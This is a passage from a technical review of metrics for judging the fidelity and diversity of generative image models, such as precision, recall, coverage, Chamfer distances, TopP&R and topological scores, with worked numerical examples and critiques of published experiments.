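GICDM gives each generated sample its own factor, chosen so that the sample's average distance to its nearest real samples matches the common value. The calculation uses only the real data, so the other generated samples can't affect it. But this step alone would make even a very unrealistic sample look normal. GICDM therefore compares the factor with those of the real samples nearby. If the difference is larger than it is for 95% of real samples, GICDM discards the generated sample and counts it as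 outside every ball.

The method runs this check with two neighbourhood sizes, one ten times as large as the other. With only the smaller size, a sample in the empty middle of the data may happen to be as far from the real samples as they are from their own neighbours, so its factor looks ordinary. This coincidence should not recur with the larger size.

With the correction, every measure stayed at 0 in the test with two pairs of spheres. For DiT-XL/2 on ImageNet, guidance raised Clipped Coverage from 0.64 to 0.83 without the correction but lowered it from 0.79 to 0.55 with it. The corrected fidelity score still rose, so both corrected scores moved in the expected direction.

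With the correction, Clipped Coverage passed 22 of the 30 checks by Räisä and colleagues and Clipped Density passed 23, up from 18 each. Salvy and colleagues had changed one of the fidelity criteria. The original rewarded a high fidelity score for normally distributed samples that vary too little, while the new one penalises a high score in 64 dimensions, where such samples lie in the empty middle of the real data. The change is reasonable, but it favours a method designed for that situation.

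The correction does not improve every measure. Salvy and colleagues compared fidelity scores with people's ability to tell real images from generated ones. The correction maintained or improved the agreement for Clipped Density and symmetric precision, but often reduced it for measures that are sensitive to real outliers. The correction also does not help detect a difference that barely changes ordinary distances. In one remaining failure, the generated data match the real data in every dimension except one, where their variance is six times as large. With 64 dimensions, this changes the typical distance between a real and a generated sample by about 2%.

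### Averaging distances instead of counting balls

Vashist and colleagues drop the balls altogether and report how far apart the nearest real and generated samples are. Their two measures come from the Chamfer distance, which researchers in computer vision use to compare sets of points in three dimensions:

$$\text{Chamfer-Coverage} = \frac{1}{|\Phi_r|}\sum_{\phi_r \in \Phi_r}\min_{\phi_g \in \Phi_g}\|\phi_r - \phi_g\|,$$

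$$\text{Chamfer-Fidelity} = \frac{1}{|\Phi_g|}\sum_{\phi_g \in \Phi_g}\min_{\phi_r \in \Phi_r}\|\phi_g - \phi_r\|.$$

Lower values are better for both measures. A more general version averages the distances to the $K$ nearest samples of the other set. Both measures are quick to compute because neither needs distances within a set. With 100,000 samples in each set, the two together took 4.2 seconds, compared with 52 for precision and recall. They also change less with the neighbourhood size. A developer can sort the real images by distance to see which ones the generator has missed.

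In the twelve-number example, the generated samples are 0.2, 0.5, 0.9, 1.1, 1.5 and 1.8, and the real mode at 10, 11 and 12 is missing. Chamfer-Fidelity is 0.27 and Chamfer-Coverage is 4.68, almost all of it from the missing mode. If the generator produces 11 instead of 1.5, Chamfer-Coverage drops to 0.42, even though that mode still receives only one sample in six. If 7 replaces 1.5, Chamfer-Coverage drops to 2.08, even though the mode is still missing and ordinary coverage does not change. So averaging distances does not solve the problem of modes receiving the wrong share of samples, and stray samples can still improve the score.

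Chamfer-Coverage is also nearly the same as an existing training objective. *Implicit Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2018) trains a generator by reducing the distance from each data example to the nearest generated sample, and *A Non-Adversarial Approach to Idempotent Generative Modelling* (2025) notes that this objective coincides with the one-sided Chamfer distance. A model trained this way needs an independent test. Vashist and Li trained theirs this way but chose a loss less sensitive to bad matches, because a real image may by chance have no close match in one round of sampling even when the generator can produce something similar. Chamfer-Coverage has no such protection, so a few real images far from any generated sample can greatly change its average.

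### Two pentagons

Vashist and colleagues begin their case against the balls with eleven points in a plane. Five real points form a regular pentagon at distance 1 from the centre. Five generated points form a larger pentagon at distance 1.118, turned by 36 degrees, and a sixth lies at the centre. With $k = 1$, the real balls have radius 1.18 and the generated balls have radius 1.12, while each real point is only 0.66 from the nearest generated one. Precision, recall, coverage and both symmetric measures are 1. The two sets also have the same mean and covariance, so the formula behind FID gives 0. Chamfer-Coverage is 0.66 and Chamfer-Fidelity is 0.72, so these two measures do show a difference.

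The result depends on having so few points. With sixty points on each ring, the real balls have radius 0.10 and the nearest generated points are 0.13 away, so precision, coverage and symmetric recall are all 0. Recall is still 1, but only because of the known problem with outliers. The generated point at the centre has a ball of radius 1.118, which contains the whole real ring.

Vashist and colleagues could fairly reply that image data are always sparse. In a feature space with many dimensions, perhaps no practical number of samples could fill the gaps the way sixty points fill a circle. The pentagons illustrate how the measures could fail, but we would need experiments with images to tell whether they do fail there.

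### Photographs with growing distortion

In the first of these experiments, Vashist and colleagues took 5,000 photographs from the LAION collection, compressed each one with an autoencoder, added noise to the compressed version and decoded it. They used the clean photographs as the real set and the distorted ones as the generated set, with DINOv2 features and $k = 3$.

| Noise level | Precision | Recall | Coverage | Chamfer-Fidelity | Chamfer-Coverage |
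|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 31.38 | 31.40 |
| 0.15 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 32.60 | 32.65 |
| 0.225 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 34.96 | 35.03 |

Precision should arguably have fallen, because the distortion was visible. Recall and coverage should not have changed much, because no subject had disappeared and every real photograph had its own distorted copy in the generated set, usually closer to it than its third-nearest real neighbour. Chamfer-Coverage rose by 12% even though the set had lost none of its variety, and Chamfer-Fidelity rose by almost the same amount. A drop in image quality increases both measures, so they are less separate than their names suggest.

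Using copies also gives an advantage in Chamfer-Fidelity that a generator should not have. When Vashist and colleagues repeated the test on ImageNet with Inception features, the distorted copies scored between 8.79 and 10.57 (lower is better). Different, undistorted ImageNet photographs scored 11.21 with the same features and $k$, even though they were compared with a larger reference set, which should have shortened their distances. Distorted copies of known photographs therefore score as more realistic than new photographs.

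### Larger samples of real photographs

The next experiment used 10,000 ImageNet photographs as the real set and replaced the generator's output with 10,000, 30,000 or 50,000 ImageNet photographs. With Inception features and $k = 1$, recall was 0.52, 0.49 and 0.50, while Chamfer-Coverage improved from 10.57 to 9.90 and 9.56. Vashist and colleagues argue that a denser set covers the data better, so a measure of diversity should improve.

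This is true if we want to judge a particular collection of images, such as one that will be used as training data. But a generator does not become more diverse when we draw more samples from it. An estimate of a fixed property should stabilize as the sample grows, and recall did not change much. Chamfer-Coverage improved, which means that the metric depends on the sample size.

The published comparison also omits coverage, which would have risen. When both sets come from the same distribution and $k = 1$, a real sample is covered if its nearest neighbour in the combined sets is a generated one. The probability of this is the fraction of the other samples that are generated, so coverage would be 0.50, 0.75 and 0.83. The same reasoning gives a symmetric precision of 0.50, 0.25 and 0.17, exactly the values that Vashist and colleagues report. Some measures based on balls therefore do respond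 to sampling density, and symmetric precision also depends heavily on sample size.

The slow improvement of Chamfer-Coverage gives a rough idea of how many dimensions matter. Using five times as many photographs shortened the average distance by 9.6%. If the two sets had no photographs in common, the $N^{-1/d}$ rule gives about 16 dimensions, far fewer than the 2,048 Inception features. Even with 16 dimensions, halving the average distance would take about 65,000 times as many photographs.

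### Photographs with a known loss of variety

Other tests in the same paper are more relevant to mode collapse because they deliberately remove variety while keeping the number of photographs fixed at 50,000. They all use Inception features, $k = 3$ and 10,000 real photographs as the reference.

| Photographs used as generated set | FID | Recall | Chamfer-Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 classes equally | 0.76 | 0.711 | 10.09 |
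| 100 classes make up half of the set | 7.72 | 0.712 | 10.26 |
| 100 classes make up 90% of the set | 26.64 | 0.740 | 11.14 |
| Only 500 classes | 7.80 | 0.558 | 11.23 |
| Only 100 classes | 35.46 | 0.362 | 12.99 |
| 10,000 photographs, five copies of each | 3.47 | 0.000 | 10.53 |

The row with only 100 classes is better evidence of oversized balls than the pentagons or the distorted photographs. If the balls contained only photographs of their own classes, recall would fall to about a tenth of 0.711, or 0.07. It was 0.36, five times as high. Some of the excess may be legitimate, since ImageNet has many similar classes, such as breeds of dog. But most readers who saw a recall of 0.36 would badly underestimate the loss, since nine tenths of the classes are missing.

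Chamfer-Coverage moved in the right direction in every row, whereas recall rose when 100 classes took up 90% of the set. But Chamfer-Coverage responded only weakly to wrong proportions. When those classes grew from a tenth to half of the set, it rose by 1.7%, while FID increased tenfold. Using 30,000 photographs instead of 50,000 in the earlier test changed Chamfer-Coverage by more than that. When a class loses half its samples, the distance to the nearest neighbour grows little, for the same reason that extra samples hardly shrink the balls.

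With five copies of each photograph, every photograph's third-nearest neighbour was an identical copy, so every ball had a radius of zero and recall was exactly 0. This overstates the loss of variety, since the set still contained 10,000 different photographs. Removing duplicates before computing recall would avoid the error.

### Current image generators

Vashist and colleagues then scored 100,000 images from each of many ImageNet generators against 100,000 real photographs. The table shows some of the results. IMM is a 2025 model that generates images in a few steps. iMF-XL/2, an improved version of MeanFlow, and Priming-L, from 2026, need only one step. Recall and the Chamfer measures use $k = 1$ and DINOv2 features scaled to unit length. The Chamfer values are multiplied by 100.

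| Model | Steps | FID | Recall | Chamfer-Fidelity | Chamfer-Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigGAN | 1 | 6.67 | 0.06 | 81.82 | 70.67 |
| StyleGAN-XL | 1 | 2.09 | 0.18 | 76.17 | 62.56 |
| DiT-XL/2 | 250 | 1.92 | 0.35 | 58.00 | 53.91 |
| IMM | 1 | 8.11 | 0.38 | 80.50 | 59.99 |
| IMM | 2 | 3.67 | 0.45 | 72.10 | 56.95 |
| IMM | 8 | 1.69 | 0.44 | 63.62 | 54.89 |
| iMF-XL/2 | 1 | 1.48 | 0.33 | 61.67 | 54.47 |
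| Priming-L | 1 | 0.93 | 0.41 | 60.66 | 54.09 |
| JiT-H/16 | 99 | 1.65 | 0.40 | 56.58 | 52.65 |
| JiT-H with FD-loss | 1 | 0.39 | 0.33 | 61.71 | 54.45 |

The two GANs do worse than every other model in the table on both recall and Chamfer-Coverage. Both measures indicate that BigGAN covers the data less well than one-step IMM, whose random samples look more varied, even though BigGAN has the better FID. The last row shows the risk of optimizing for FID. The model in that row uses a loss function that directly reduces a Fréchet distance in Inception features. It has an FID of 0.39 with a single step, but its recall and both Chamfer measures are worse than those of JiT-H/16 with 99 steps.

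One-step IMM has slightly better recall than DiT (0.38 against 0.35) but much worse Chamfer-Coverage (59.99 against 53.91). IMM's Chamfer-Coverage improves with each increase in steps, whereas its recall peaks at two steps and then slips. Since more steps generally improve a model, Vashist and colleagues conclude that recall is unreliable.

More steps may improve image quality without adding variety, though, and both recall and Chamfer-Coverage are known to be affected by quality. One-step IMM has a Chamfer-Fidelity of 80.50, nearly as bad as BigGAN's. Poor, scattered images have large balls, which could inflate one-step IMM's recall. Poor images are also far from every real photograph, which raises Chamfer-Coverage however varied they are. DiT's default settings include guidance, which usually reduces variety, so its lower recall may be partly correct. To settle the matter, someone would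 need to measure the variety of both sets of images independently of their quality.

Chamfer distances also have no fixed ideal value. Even two sets of real photographs have a distance above zero, and its size depends on the features and the number of samples. In the tests with 10,000 photographs per set, Chamfer-Coverage was about 10.5 with Inception features and 31.3 with features from the largest DINOv2 network. A value of 53.91 therefore does not show how close DiT is to perfect coverage.

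Scoring a second set of real photographs alongside the models would fix this. The benchmark doesn't include such a set, but Vashist and colleagues also report results for DINOv2 features without scaling to unit length, which allow a rough comparison. A set of 50,000 real photographs had a Chamfer-Coverage of 26.80, while 100,000 images from DiT had 29.74 and 100,000 from BigGAN had 38.56. The lowest value for any generator was 28.63. The generators had twice as many samples, which should have lowered their scores, yet even the best of them did not come as close to the real photographs as the smaller set of other photographs did.

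## What other ways of approximating the two manifolds have been tried?

Nearest-neighbour balls are one way to build a region from samples. Researchers have also drawn a single sphere around the typical samples, given each ball a gradual edge, or kept only the places where an estimated density is clearly above zero. Other work instead compares the shapes of the two sets, for example by counting their pieces and holes.

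### A sphere around the typical samples

An ideal support includes a generator's rarest outputs on the same terms as its most common ones. Alaa, van Breugel and colleagues (2021), in *How Faithful is your Synthetic Data?*, restrict it to typical outputs. Their β-support, $S_Q^\beta$, is the region of smallest volume that holds a fraction $\beta$ of the model's probability. With $\beta = 0.9$, it leaves out the most thinly spread tenth of the output. β-recall is the share of the real data inside this region,

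$$R_\beta = P(S_Q^\beta).$$

The matching measure of fidelity, α-precision, is the share of generated data inside the α-support of the real distribution. If the two distributions are identical, $R_\beta$ equals $\beta$ for every $\beta$. Alaa and colleagues therefore compute the whole curve and summarise its distance from that straight line:

$$\text{integrated β-recall} = 1 - 2\int_0^1 |R_\beta - \beta|\, d\beta.$$

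This definition accounts for proportions. If eights make up a tenth of the data but a thousandth of the output, and the other nine digits are correct, the β-support consists almost entirely of the other digits. $R_\beta$ is then about $0.9\beta$, and integrated β-recall is about 0.90 instead of the ideal 1.

Alaa and colleagues proved that both curves are perfect only if the distributions are identical. To see why, let $p$ and $q$ be the densities of the real and generated data. Each α-support is a region where $p$ exceeds some level, so integrating a perfect α-precision curve over all levels gives $\int pq = \int p^2$. Similarly, a perfect β-recall curve gives $\int pq = \int q^2$. Together they give $\int (p-q)^2 = 0$.

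The estimate is much cruder than the definition. Alaa and colleagues illustrate that, for photographs of two breeds of cat, the smallest region with a given probability may consist of two separate pieces. Finding such a region is hard even for a known distribution, so they use a sphere instead. The sphere is centred on the average of the generated feature vectors and contains a fraction $\beta$ of the generated samples. A real sample counts as covered if the ball around it that reaches its $k$th nearest real neighbour contains a generated sample from inside the sphere. At $\beta = 1$ the sphere contains every generated sample, so the result is ordinary coverage.

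The average is a poor guide to what is typical when the data have several modes. If a generator produces 0, 1, 2, 10, 11 and 12 plus a stray 6, the average is 6. A sphere growing from that average takes in the stray sample first, then 2 and 10, and finally 0 and 12. Alaa and colleagues try to avoid this by training a network that gathers the real data around one centre. But the training loss is lowest when the network sends every input to that centre, so gathering the data too tightly can erase the differences that the test should measure.

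These measures are now common for synthetic tables, such as patient records. *TVineSynth* (2025) uses the integrated versions of both to evaluate a generator of tabular data. *Creation begins with understanding* (2026) uses a "naive" α-precision that skips the special network and measures distances from the centre of the normalised real data. This version depends only on distance from the centre, so if the real data form clusters to its left and right, generated clusters at the same distances above and below it would score perfectly.

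Alaa and colleagues tested how the measures respond to mode dropping, using 10,000 digits from a GAN trained on MNIST. They replaced digits from 1 to 9 with zeros, with increasing probability. Integrated β-recall declined as the share of zeros grew, while ordinary recall did not change until the other digits had disappeared. Coverage on its own also declines in such tests, so the balls around the real samples probably account for part of the decline. The sphere should add to the decline, because the average moves towards the zeros and the smaller spheres then exclude the other digits.

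### A probability in place of yes or no

A finite sample cannot settle whether a point near the edge of a support lies inside it. Park and Kim therefore give each real sample a probability of belonging to the generated support. The probability is 1 at a generated sample and falls in a straight line to 0 at a distance $R$. For a real sample $x_i$ and generated samples $y_1, \dots, y_M$, the combined score is

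$$1 - \prod_{j=1}^{M} \left(1 - \max\left(0,\, 1 - \frac{\|x_i - y_j\|}{R}\right)\right),$$

and probabilistic recall is the average of this score over the real samples. All generated samples share the same $R$, which Park and Kim set to 1.2 times the average distance to the fourth-nearest generated neighbour.

In the twelve-number example, the generated samples are 0.2, 0.5, 0.9, 1.1, 1.5 and 1.8. The average fourth-neighbour distance is 1, so $R$ is 1.2. The real samples 0, 1 and 2 score 0.95, 1.00 and 0.95, and 10, 11 and 12 score 0, which gives a probabilistic recall of 0.48. If the generator produces 7 instead of 1.5, ordinary recall rises from 0.50 to 1. Probabilistic recall rises only to 0.50, because $R$ grows to 2.56 but the distance from 7 to 10 is 3, so 10, 11 and 12 still score 0.

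The shared radius should also help detect modes that fade gradually, because the balls in a thinning mode stay about the same size and leave gaps between them.

In Park and Kim's experiments, the gradual edge and the shared radius each reduced the effect of an outlier, and the two worked best together. Guidance had raised coverage, but it lowered ADM's probabilistic recall from 0.732 to 0.587, as it should. BigGAN's probabilistic recall was 0.465.

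The formula multiplies the probabilities as if they were independent, although neighbouring generated samples carry much the same information. Many small probabilities can therefore combine into a score near 1. For example, a real sample just under distance $R$ from 200 generated samples, with a probability of 0.02 from each, scores 0.98. Such cases become more likely as the dimension grows. The effect of the factor of 1.2 also depends on the dimension of the feature space. Where the data are evenly dense, it includes 1.44 times as many samples in a plane but about 18 times as many in 16 dimensions. *Unifying and extending Precision Recall metrics for assessing generative models* also groups this measure with recall and coverage as estimates of the extreme values of the precision-recall curve.

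### Keeping only the significant part of a density

Kim, Jang and colleagues (2023), in *TopP&R*, start from an estimate of the density. They place a small smooth bump, called a kernel, on each sample and average the bumps. With $n$ samples in $d$ dimensions, a kernel $K$ and a bandwidth $h$ that sets the width of the bumps, the estimate is

$$\hat p(x) = \frac{1}{n h^d}\sum_{i=1}^{n} K\left(\frac{x - x_i}{h}\right).$$

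They then ask how large an error in this estimate could arise by chance. A bootstrap answers this by resampling the data many times and recording how far the estimate moves at its worst point. The result is a cut-off $c$, and the estimated support is the region where the density exceeds it. An isolated outlier has only its own bump, which usually falls below the cut-off. If $\hat p$ and $c_r$ come from the real samples and $\hat q$ and $c_g$ from the generated ones, the recall measure is

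$$\text{TopR} = \frac{\text{number of real } x_i \text{ with } \hat p(x_i) > c_r \text{ and } \hat q(x_i) > c_g}{\text{number of real } x_i \text{ with } \hat p(x_i) > c_r}.$$

The denominator leaves out real samples that look like noise. This protects the score from mislabelled or corrupted data, but if a genuine rare group falls below the cut-off, a generator could drop it without lowering the score. Kim and colleagues found that the measure still followed the trend on a dataset with some small classes, so the risk depends on how small the group is.

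In their main test of mode dropping, they used data with seven modes in 64 dimensions and moved samples from six of the modes simultaneously into the seventh. Ordinary recall did not change and coverage fell slowly, while TopR came closest to the reference line. They found the same pattern with photographs from ten ImageNet classes.

Kim and colleagues proved that TopR approaches ideal recall as the number of samples grows, even if a small share of them is corrupted. Ideal recall should stay at 1 until a mode disappears completely, but TopR falls earlier because, with 10,000 samples, a thinning mode drops below the cut-off and counts as noise. With enough samples, the cut-off would approach zero and the mode would count again. TopR's early fall is useful in practice, but it results from the limited number of samples.

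The theorem also requires $h$ to shrink while $nh^d$ keeps growing. To make this manageable, Kim and colleagues project the features at random onto 32 dimensions. Even then, halving $h$ without reducing $nh^d$ takes $2^{32}$, or about 4.3 billion, times as many samples. We can therefore conclude little from the guarantee about a test with 10,000 samples, and the results depend on choosing a good bandwidth. The projection also adds error, typically changing the distance between two samples by about an eighth if its directions come from a normal distribution.

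### Pieces, holes and persistence

Topology studies the properties of a shape that don't change when it is stretched or bent. The two useful here are the number of separate pieces, called connected components, and the number of holes.

On a clock face of radius 1, we draw a line between any two of the twelve hour marks that are at most a distance $\varepsilon$ apart, and fill in a triangle whenever all three of its sides are present. While $\varepsilon$ is below 0.52, there are no lines and the marks form twelve components. At 0.52, each mark connects to its neighbours, which leaves one component with one hole. The hole remains until $\varepsilon$ reaches 1.73, when lines join the marks at 12, 4 and 8 and their triangle covers the centre.

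No single $\varepsilon$ is right, so topologists record the value at which each component or hole appears, called its birth, and the value at which it disappears, called its death. The difference is its persistence. The hole in the clock lasts from 0.52 to 1.73, a persistence of 1.21. Four stray points at the corners of a square with sides of 0.2 also enclose a hole, but it lasts only from 0.20 to 0.28. Long-lasting features probably belong to the underlying shape, and brief ones are usually accidents of sampling. A barcode displays every feature as a bar from its birth to its death.

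If a generator never produces the marks at 1, 2 and 3, the ring has a gap of 1.73 between 12 and 4, so it closes only as the middle fills in. The hole therefore never appears, which shows that part of the data is missing.

### The Geometry Score

Khrulkov and Oseledets (2018), in *Geometry Score*, used holes to compare GAN output with real data. Building triangles from thousands of images would be too slow, so they pick 64 images at random as landmarks and use the full set of images as witnesses. A witness $w$ supports a line or triangle if its corners are the landmarks nearest to $w$, with some slack $\alpha$. In symbols, every corner $l$ and every other landmark $l'$ must satisfy

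$$d(w, l)^2 \le d(w, l')^2 + \alpha.$$

As $\alpha$ rises from 0 to a maximum $\alpha_{\max}$, more lines and triangles appear, and holes form and fill. For each number $i$, the algorithm computes the fraction of this range during which there are exactly $i$ holes. It repeats the process with new landmarks, by default 10,000 times, and averages the fractions. The resulting $m(i)$ add up to 1, so Khrulkov and Oseledets interpret them as degrees of confidence in each number of holes. The final score compares the two sets:

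$$\text{Geometry Score} = \sum_{i=0}^{99} \big(m_{\text{real}}(i) - m_{\text{gen}}(i)\big)^2.$$

We can imitate the last step with the clock face by letting $\varepsilon$ run from 0 to 1.73. The complete clock has no hole for 30% of the range and one hole for 70%. The clock without 1, 2 and 3 has no hole over the whole range, so the score is $(0.3 - 1)^2 + (0.7 - 0)^2 = 0.98$.

To test the measure on mode collapse, Khrulkov and Oseledets trained two GANs on CelebA faces. One had the standard design. They weakened the other by giving its generator only eight random inputs and very few filters. For the standard GAN, the distribution of holes almost matched that of the real faces, with a score of 0.014. For the weak one, the most likely number of holes was zero, and inspection confirmed that its images had little variety. During training, the standard GAN's score fell quickly while the weak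 GAN's stayed high. The Inception Score, an older measure based on how a classifier labels the generated images, did not show this difference. But the collapse was extreme, so the experiment gives little idea of how their score would respond if only one kind of face were missing.

The measure is also slow. One repetition for a single class of MNIST digits took about 0.9 seconds on a laptop, so 10,000 repetitions would take two and a half hours.

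A more basic problem is that the algorithm summarises each set on its own. Adding the same amount to every generated value moves the set away from the data but leaves its holes unchanged, as Khrulkov and Oseledets acknowledge. They recommend using the score alongside others, such as FID. *Manifold Topology Divergence* (Barannikov, Trofimov and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated the problem by comparing MNIST's handwritten fives with the same fives flipped vertically, which look more like twos. The Geometry Score between the two sets was 0.0.

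*Topology Distance* (Horak, Yu and Salimi-Khorshidi, 2020) compares connected components instead of holes, and uses network features instead of pixels. For each set, it lists how long each component lasts before merging with another, then sorts the two lists and takes the Euclidean distance between them. It could tell a single normal distribution from a mixture of two with the same overall mean and covariance, which FID cannot do. But it also summarises each set separately, so a shifted copy of the real data still gets a perfect score.

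### Comparing the two sets together

Barannikov and colleagues solve this problem by pooling the samples from both sets. To find what the generated set $Q$ lacks relative to the real set $P$, they set all distances within $Q$ to zero, which turns the generated samples into a single solid block, and leave the other distances unchanged. They then raise the threshold as before and record the features that form. If the two sets coincide, every feature disappears as soon as it appears, so the barcode is empty. Longer bars indicate larger differences between the sets.

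The Manifold Topology Divergence is the total length of the bars for one-dimensional holes, averaged over repeated random subsamples. The default is 1,000 samples from $P$ and 10,000 from $Q$, and 10 to 100 repetitions are usually enough. Swapping $P$ and $Q$ gives a second score, and Barannikov and colleagues relate the two scores to precision and recall.

The new measure gives the flipped fives a score of 6,154, whereas the Geometry Score was zero. A second test used five normally distributed clusters in a plane. One GAN reached all five, while another covered two poorly and missed the rest. The new measure could distinguish the two GANs, but the Geometry Score could not.

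Barannikov and colleagues also altered CIFAR-10 photographs in five ways: dropping classes, adding foreign ones, removing variety within classes, erasing rectangles and adding noise. The new score nearly always rose with the severity of the change. Its average rank correlation with severity was 0.89 (a perfect ordering would give 1), compared with 0.36 for the Geometry Score, which rose steadily only for added classes and for the loss of variety within classes. FID also did well, so the test does not show that topology is necessary for detecting these changes.

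The method can be more useful where there is no suitable image network. Barannikov and colleagues tracked a GAN as it learned to generate 3D chair shapes. At epoch 50, the generated shapes suddenly spread over a much larger region than the real ones. The divergence peaked at that point, while the standard measures, including a form of coverage, kept improving.

Later results are less favourable. Kim and colleagues used the divergence to rank six GANs trained on CIFAR-10. With VGG-16 features, ACGAN came first and StyleGAN2 fourth, although StyleGAN2 had a much better FID (3.78 against 33.39). StyleGAN2 came first when they used features from a different network, SwAV. The joint construction fixes the blind spot for shifted copies, but its results still depend on which distances the tester uses.

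### Missing clusters, filled holes and unequal weights

Topological measures can detect a missing cluster because the number of long-lasting components changes. They can also detect a filled hole, which nearest-neighbour measures may overlook. Suppose a generator reproduces all twelve clock marks and adds one sample at the centre. Recall and coverage are both 1. With $k = 3$, the ball around each real mark has radius 1 and just reaches the centre, so precision is also 1. But the added sample connects to all the marks at $\varepsilon = 1$, which fills the hole earlier and reduces its persistence from 1.21 to 0.48. In real data, photographs of an object turning through a full circle might form a hole, and a generator that blends opposite views would fill it.

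With unequal weights, one sample may be enough to restore a missing component, and further samples add little. The next table shows this for the real samples 0, 1, 2, 10, 11 and 12. It gives the Topology Distance and the lifetime of the longest-lasting component in the joint construction. Barannikov and colleagues use this lifetime as an alternative to adding up the holes.

| Generated samples | What they represent | Topology Distance | Longest component, joint construction |
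|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 1, 1.8, 10.2, 11, 11.8 | Both modes in the right proportion | 0.57 | 0.2 |
| 0.2, 0.5, 0.9, 1.1, 1.5, 1.8 | Right-hand mode missing | 7.73 | 8 |
| 0.2, 0.5, 0.9, 1.1, 1.8, 11 | One sample in the right-hand mode | 1.74 | 1 |
| 100, 101, 102, 110, 111, 112 | Shifted copy of the data | 0 | 88 |

A single sample at 11 removes most of the penalty in both columns, even though the right-hand mode still has only a sixth of the output instead of half. The remaining difference comes from the spacing of the samples. In a larger set, a mode could have a tenth of its proper share of the samples and still be dense enough to look complete.

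The standard Manifold Topology Divergence would be zero in the second row, even though half the data have no counterpart. It counts holes, and in the joint construction a hole is a loop that leaves the block of generated samples and returns to it. In the second row, every such loop fills in as soon as it closes. In more dimensions, a missing cluster can create holes because its points connect to the block at slightly different distances, which is how the measure could respond in the five-cluster test. The components show the gap directly, so a tester looking for missing clusters should check them too.

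### Local dimension and connection thresholds

Two other measures use geometric quantities that are simpler to compute than holes. Barua, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Quality Evaluation of GANs Using Cross Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, use the local dimension of the data. A ball's volume grows faster with its radius in more dimensions, so we can estimate the dimension from how quickly neighbours accumulate with distance. If $r_1, \dots, r_k$ are the distances from a point to its $k$ nearest neighbours, the estimate is

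$$\left(\ln r_k - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \ln r_i\right)^{-1}.$$

CrossLID computes this for each real sample using its generated neighbours, then averages the results. A real sample far from all the generated ones is almost equally far from each of its nearest generated neighbours, so the bracket is small and the estimate is large. In the twelve-number example with $k = 3$ and the right-hand mode missing, the estimate for the real sample 1 is 0.9, close to the true dimension of 1. The real sample 10 is 8.2, 8.5 and 8.9 away from its three nearest generated neighbours, which gives an estimate of 23.5.

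CrossLID has to be averaged over real samples to detect mode collapse. Each sample from a collapsed generator may have plenty of real neighbours, so averaging over generated samples would not reveal the missing data. Barua and colleagues tested CrossLID by reducing the number of distinct images or classes in a set of real images and refilling the set with copies. On all four datasets, CrossLID worsened as either change became more severe, as did FID. CrossLID can also score each class separately, with labels needed only for the real data. Barua and colleagues used these scores to train a GAN on more examples of the classes it was learning badly, which prevented collapse in an MNIST model that otherwise collapsed.

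CrossLID is also poor at detecting wrong proportions. If the generator produces 11 instead of 1.5, the value for the real sample 10 drops from 23.5 to 1.3, almost the value for a well-covered sample. A high score can also mean that the data have many dimensions, so it has to be compared with the score of real data against other real data.

Tong (2025), in *Manifold Percolation*, measures how easily the samples connect. The connection threshold $\varepsilon_c$ is the smallest distance at which the largest connected group contains half of them. For $N$ samples spread evenly over a manifold of volume $V$ and dimension $d$,

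$$\varepsilon_c \propto \left(\frac{V}{N}\right)^{1/d}.$$

The percolation shift is the generated threshold minus the real one. If the generated manifold is smaller, the same number of samples lie closer together and the shift is negative. Tong confirmed this with a mixture of normal distributions whose centres stayed fixed while their spread shrank. As a diffusion model trained, FID improved from 25.74 at epoch 180 to 25.02 at epoch 270, while the shift fell from −0.19 to −1.15. Tong interprets this as hidden mode collapse. Images generated along paths between two samples also changed less smoothly at epoch 270, but Tong had no independent count of what the model had stopped producing.

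The threshold can fall even when the support stays the same. Tong's formula for uneven densities replaces $V$ with $1/\int p^2$, which becomes smaller when samples concentrate in part of the same region. This concentration is a loss of variety, but it does not show that the manifold has shrunk. The measure also summarises each set separately, so a copy of the data moved elsewhere in the space has a shift of zero.

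It is also not very sensitive to a single missing mode. In ten dimensions, losing a tenth of the volume lowers the threshold by about 1%, and losing half lowers it by 7%. If the data form ten well-separated clusters of equal size, the largest group contains half the data only when five clusters merge. The threshold then measures the gaps between clusters, and dropping one cluster may not change it.

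The theorem that links a smaller threshold to a smaller manifold assumes that both manifolds have the same dimension and both samples are the same size. A tester can easily match the sample sizes, but a collapsing generator may well change the dimension. With 10,000 samples, going from 10 to 12 dimensions would raise the threshold by about 17% if everything else in the formula stayed the same. A little noise in two extra directions could therefore hide the loss of half the volume, and losing two dimensions could make the generator's manifold appear to have shrunk far more than it had.

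## How should the neighbourhood size and the number of samples be chosen?

Equal sample sizes matter as much for nearest-neighbour balls as for connection thresholds. Using balls also requires choosing $k$, the number of neighbours that sets each radius. If $k$ is too small, the balls leave gaps, and good samples in the gaps count against the model. If $k$ is too large, the balls cover empty space or even part of another mode.

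The second problem can appear abruptly. In the twelve-number example, the real samples are 0, 1, 2, 10, 11 and 12, and the generator misses the right-hand mode. Coverage is 0.50 for $k = 1$, 2 and 3. With $k = 4$, the ball around the real sample 10 extends to its fourth-nearest real neighbour, 1, so it has radius 9 and contains the generated samples 1.1, 1.5 and 1.8. The balls around 11 and 12 also extend to 1, so coverage jumps to 1.00 although the generator still produces nothing in that mode.

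This happens because each mode has only three real samples, so a ball that reaches more than two neighbours must extend outside the mode. In general, $k$ should be well below the number of real samples in the smallest mode that matters to the tester. For example, if a kind of picture makes up 0.05% of 10,000 photographs, it has only five examples, so with $k = 5$ the ball around each one must include a picture of another kind.

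### One model at seven values of k

Vashist and colleagues scored 10,000 images from the one-step generator iMF-XL/2 against 10,000 ImageNet photographs, using Inception features and values of $k$ from 1 to 100.

| $k$ | Precision | Recall | Density | Coverage | Chamfer-Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.44 | 1.06 | 0.50 | 10.65 |
| 3 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 1.08 | 0.88 | 11.17 |
| 5 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 1.07 | 0.97 | 11.56 |
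| 10 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 1.07 | 1.00 | 12.37 |
| 20 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 1.08 | 1.00 | 13.44 |
| 50 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 1.09 | 1.00 | 14.63 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 1.10 | 1.00 | 15.24 |

As $k$ increases, recall rises from 0.44 to 0.98 and coverage from 0.50 to 1.00, although the model stays the same. Vashist and colleagues conclude that testers must tune $k$ for each evaluation. Chamfer-Coverage changes less, but it still rises by 43% over the same range, so it needs a fixed $k$ too.

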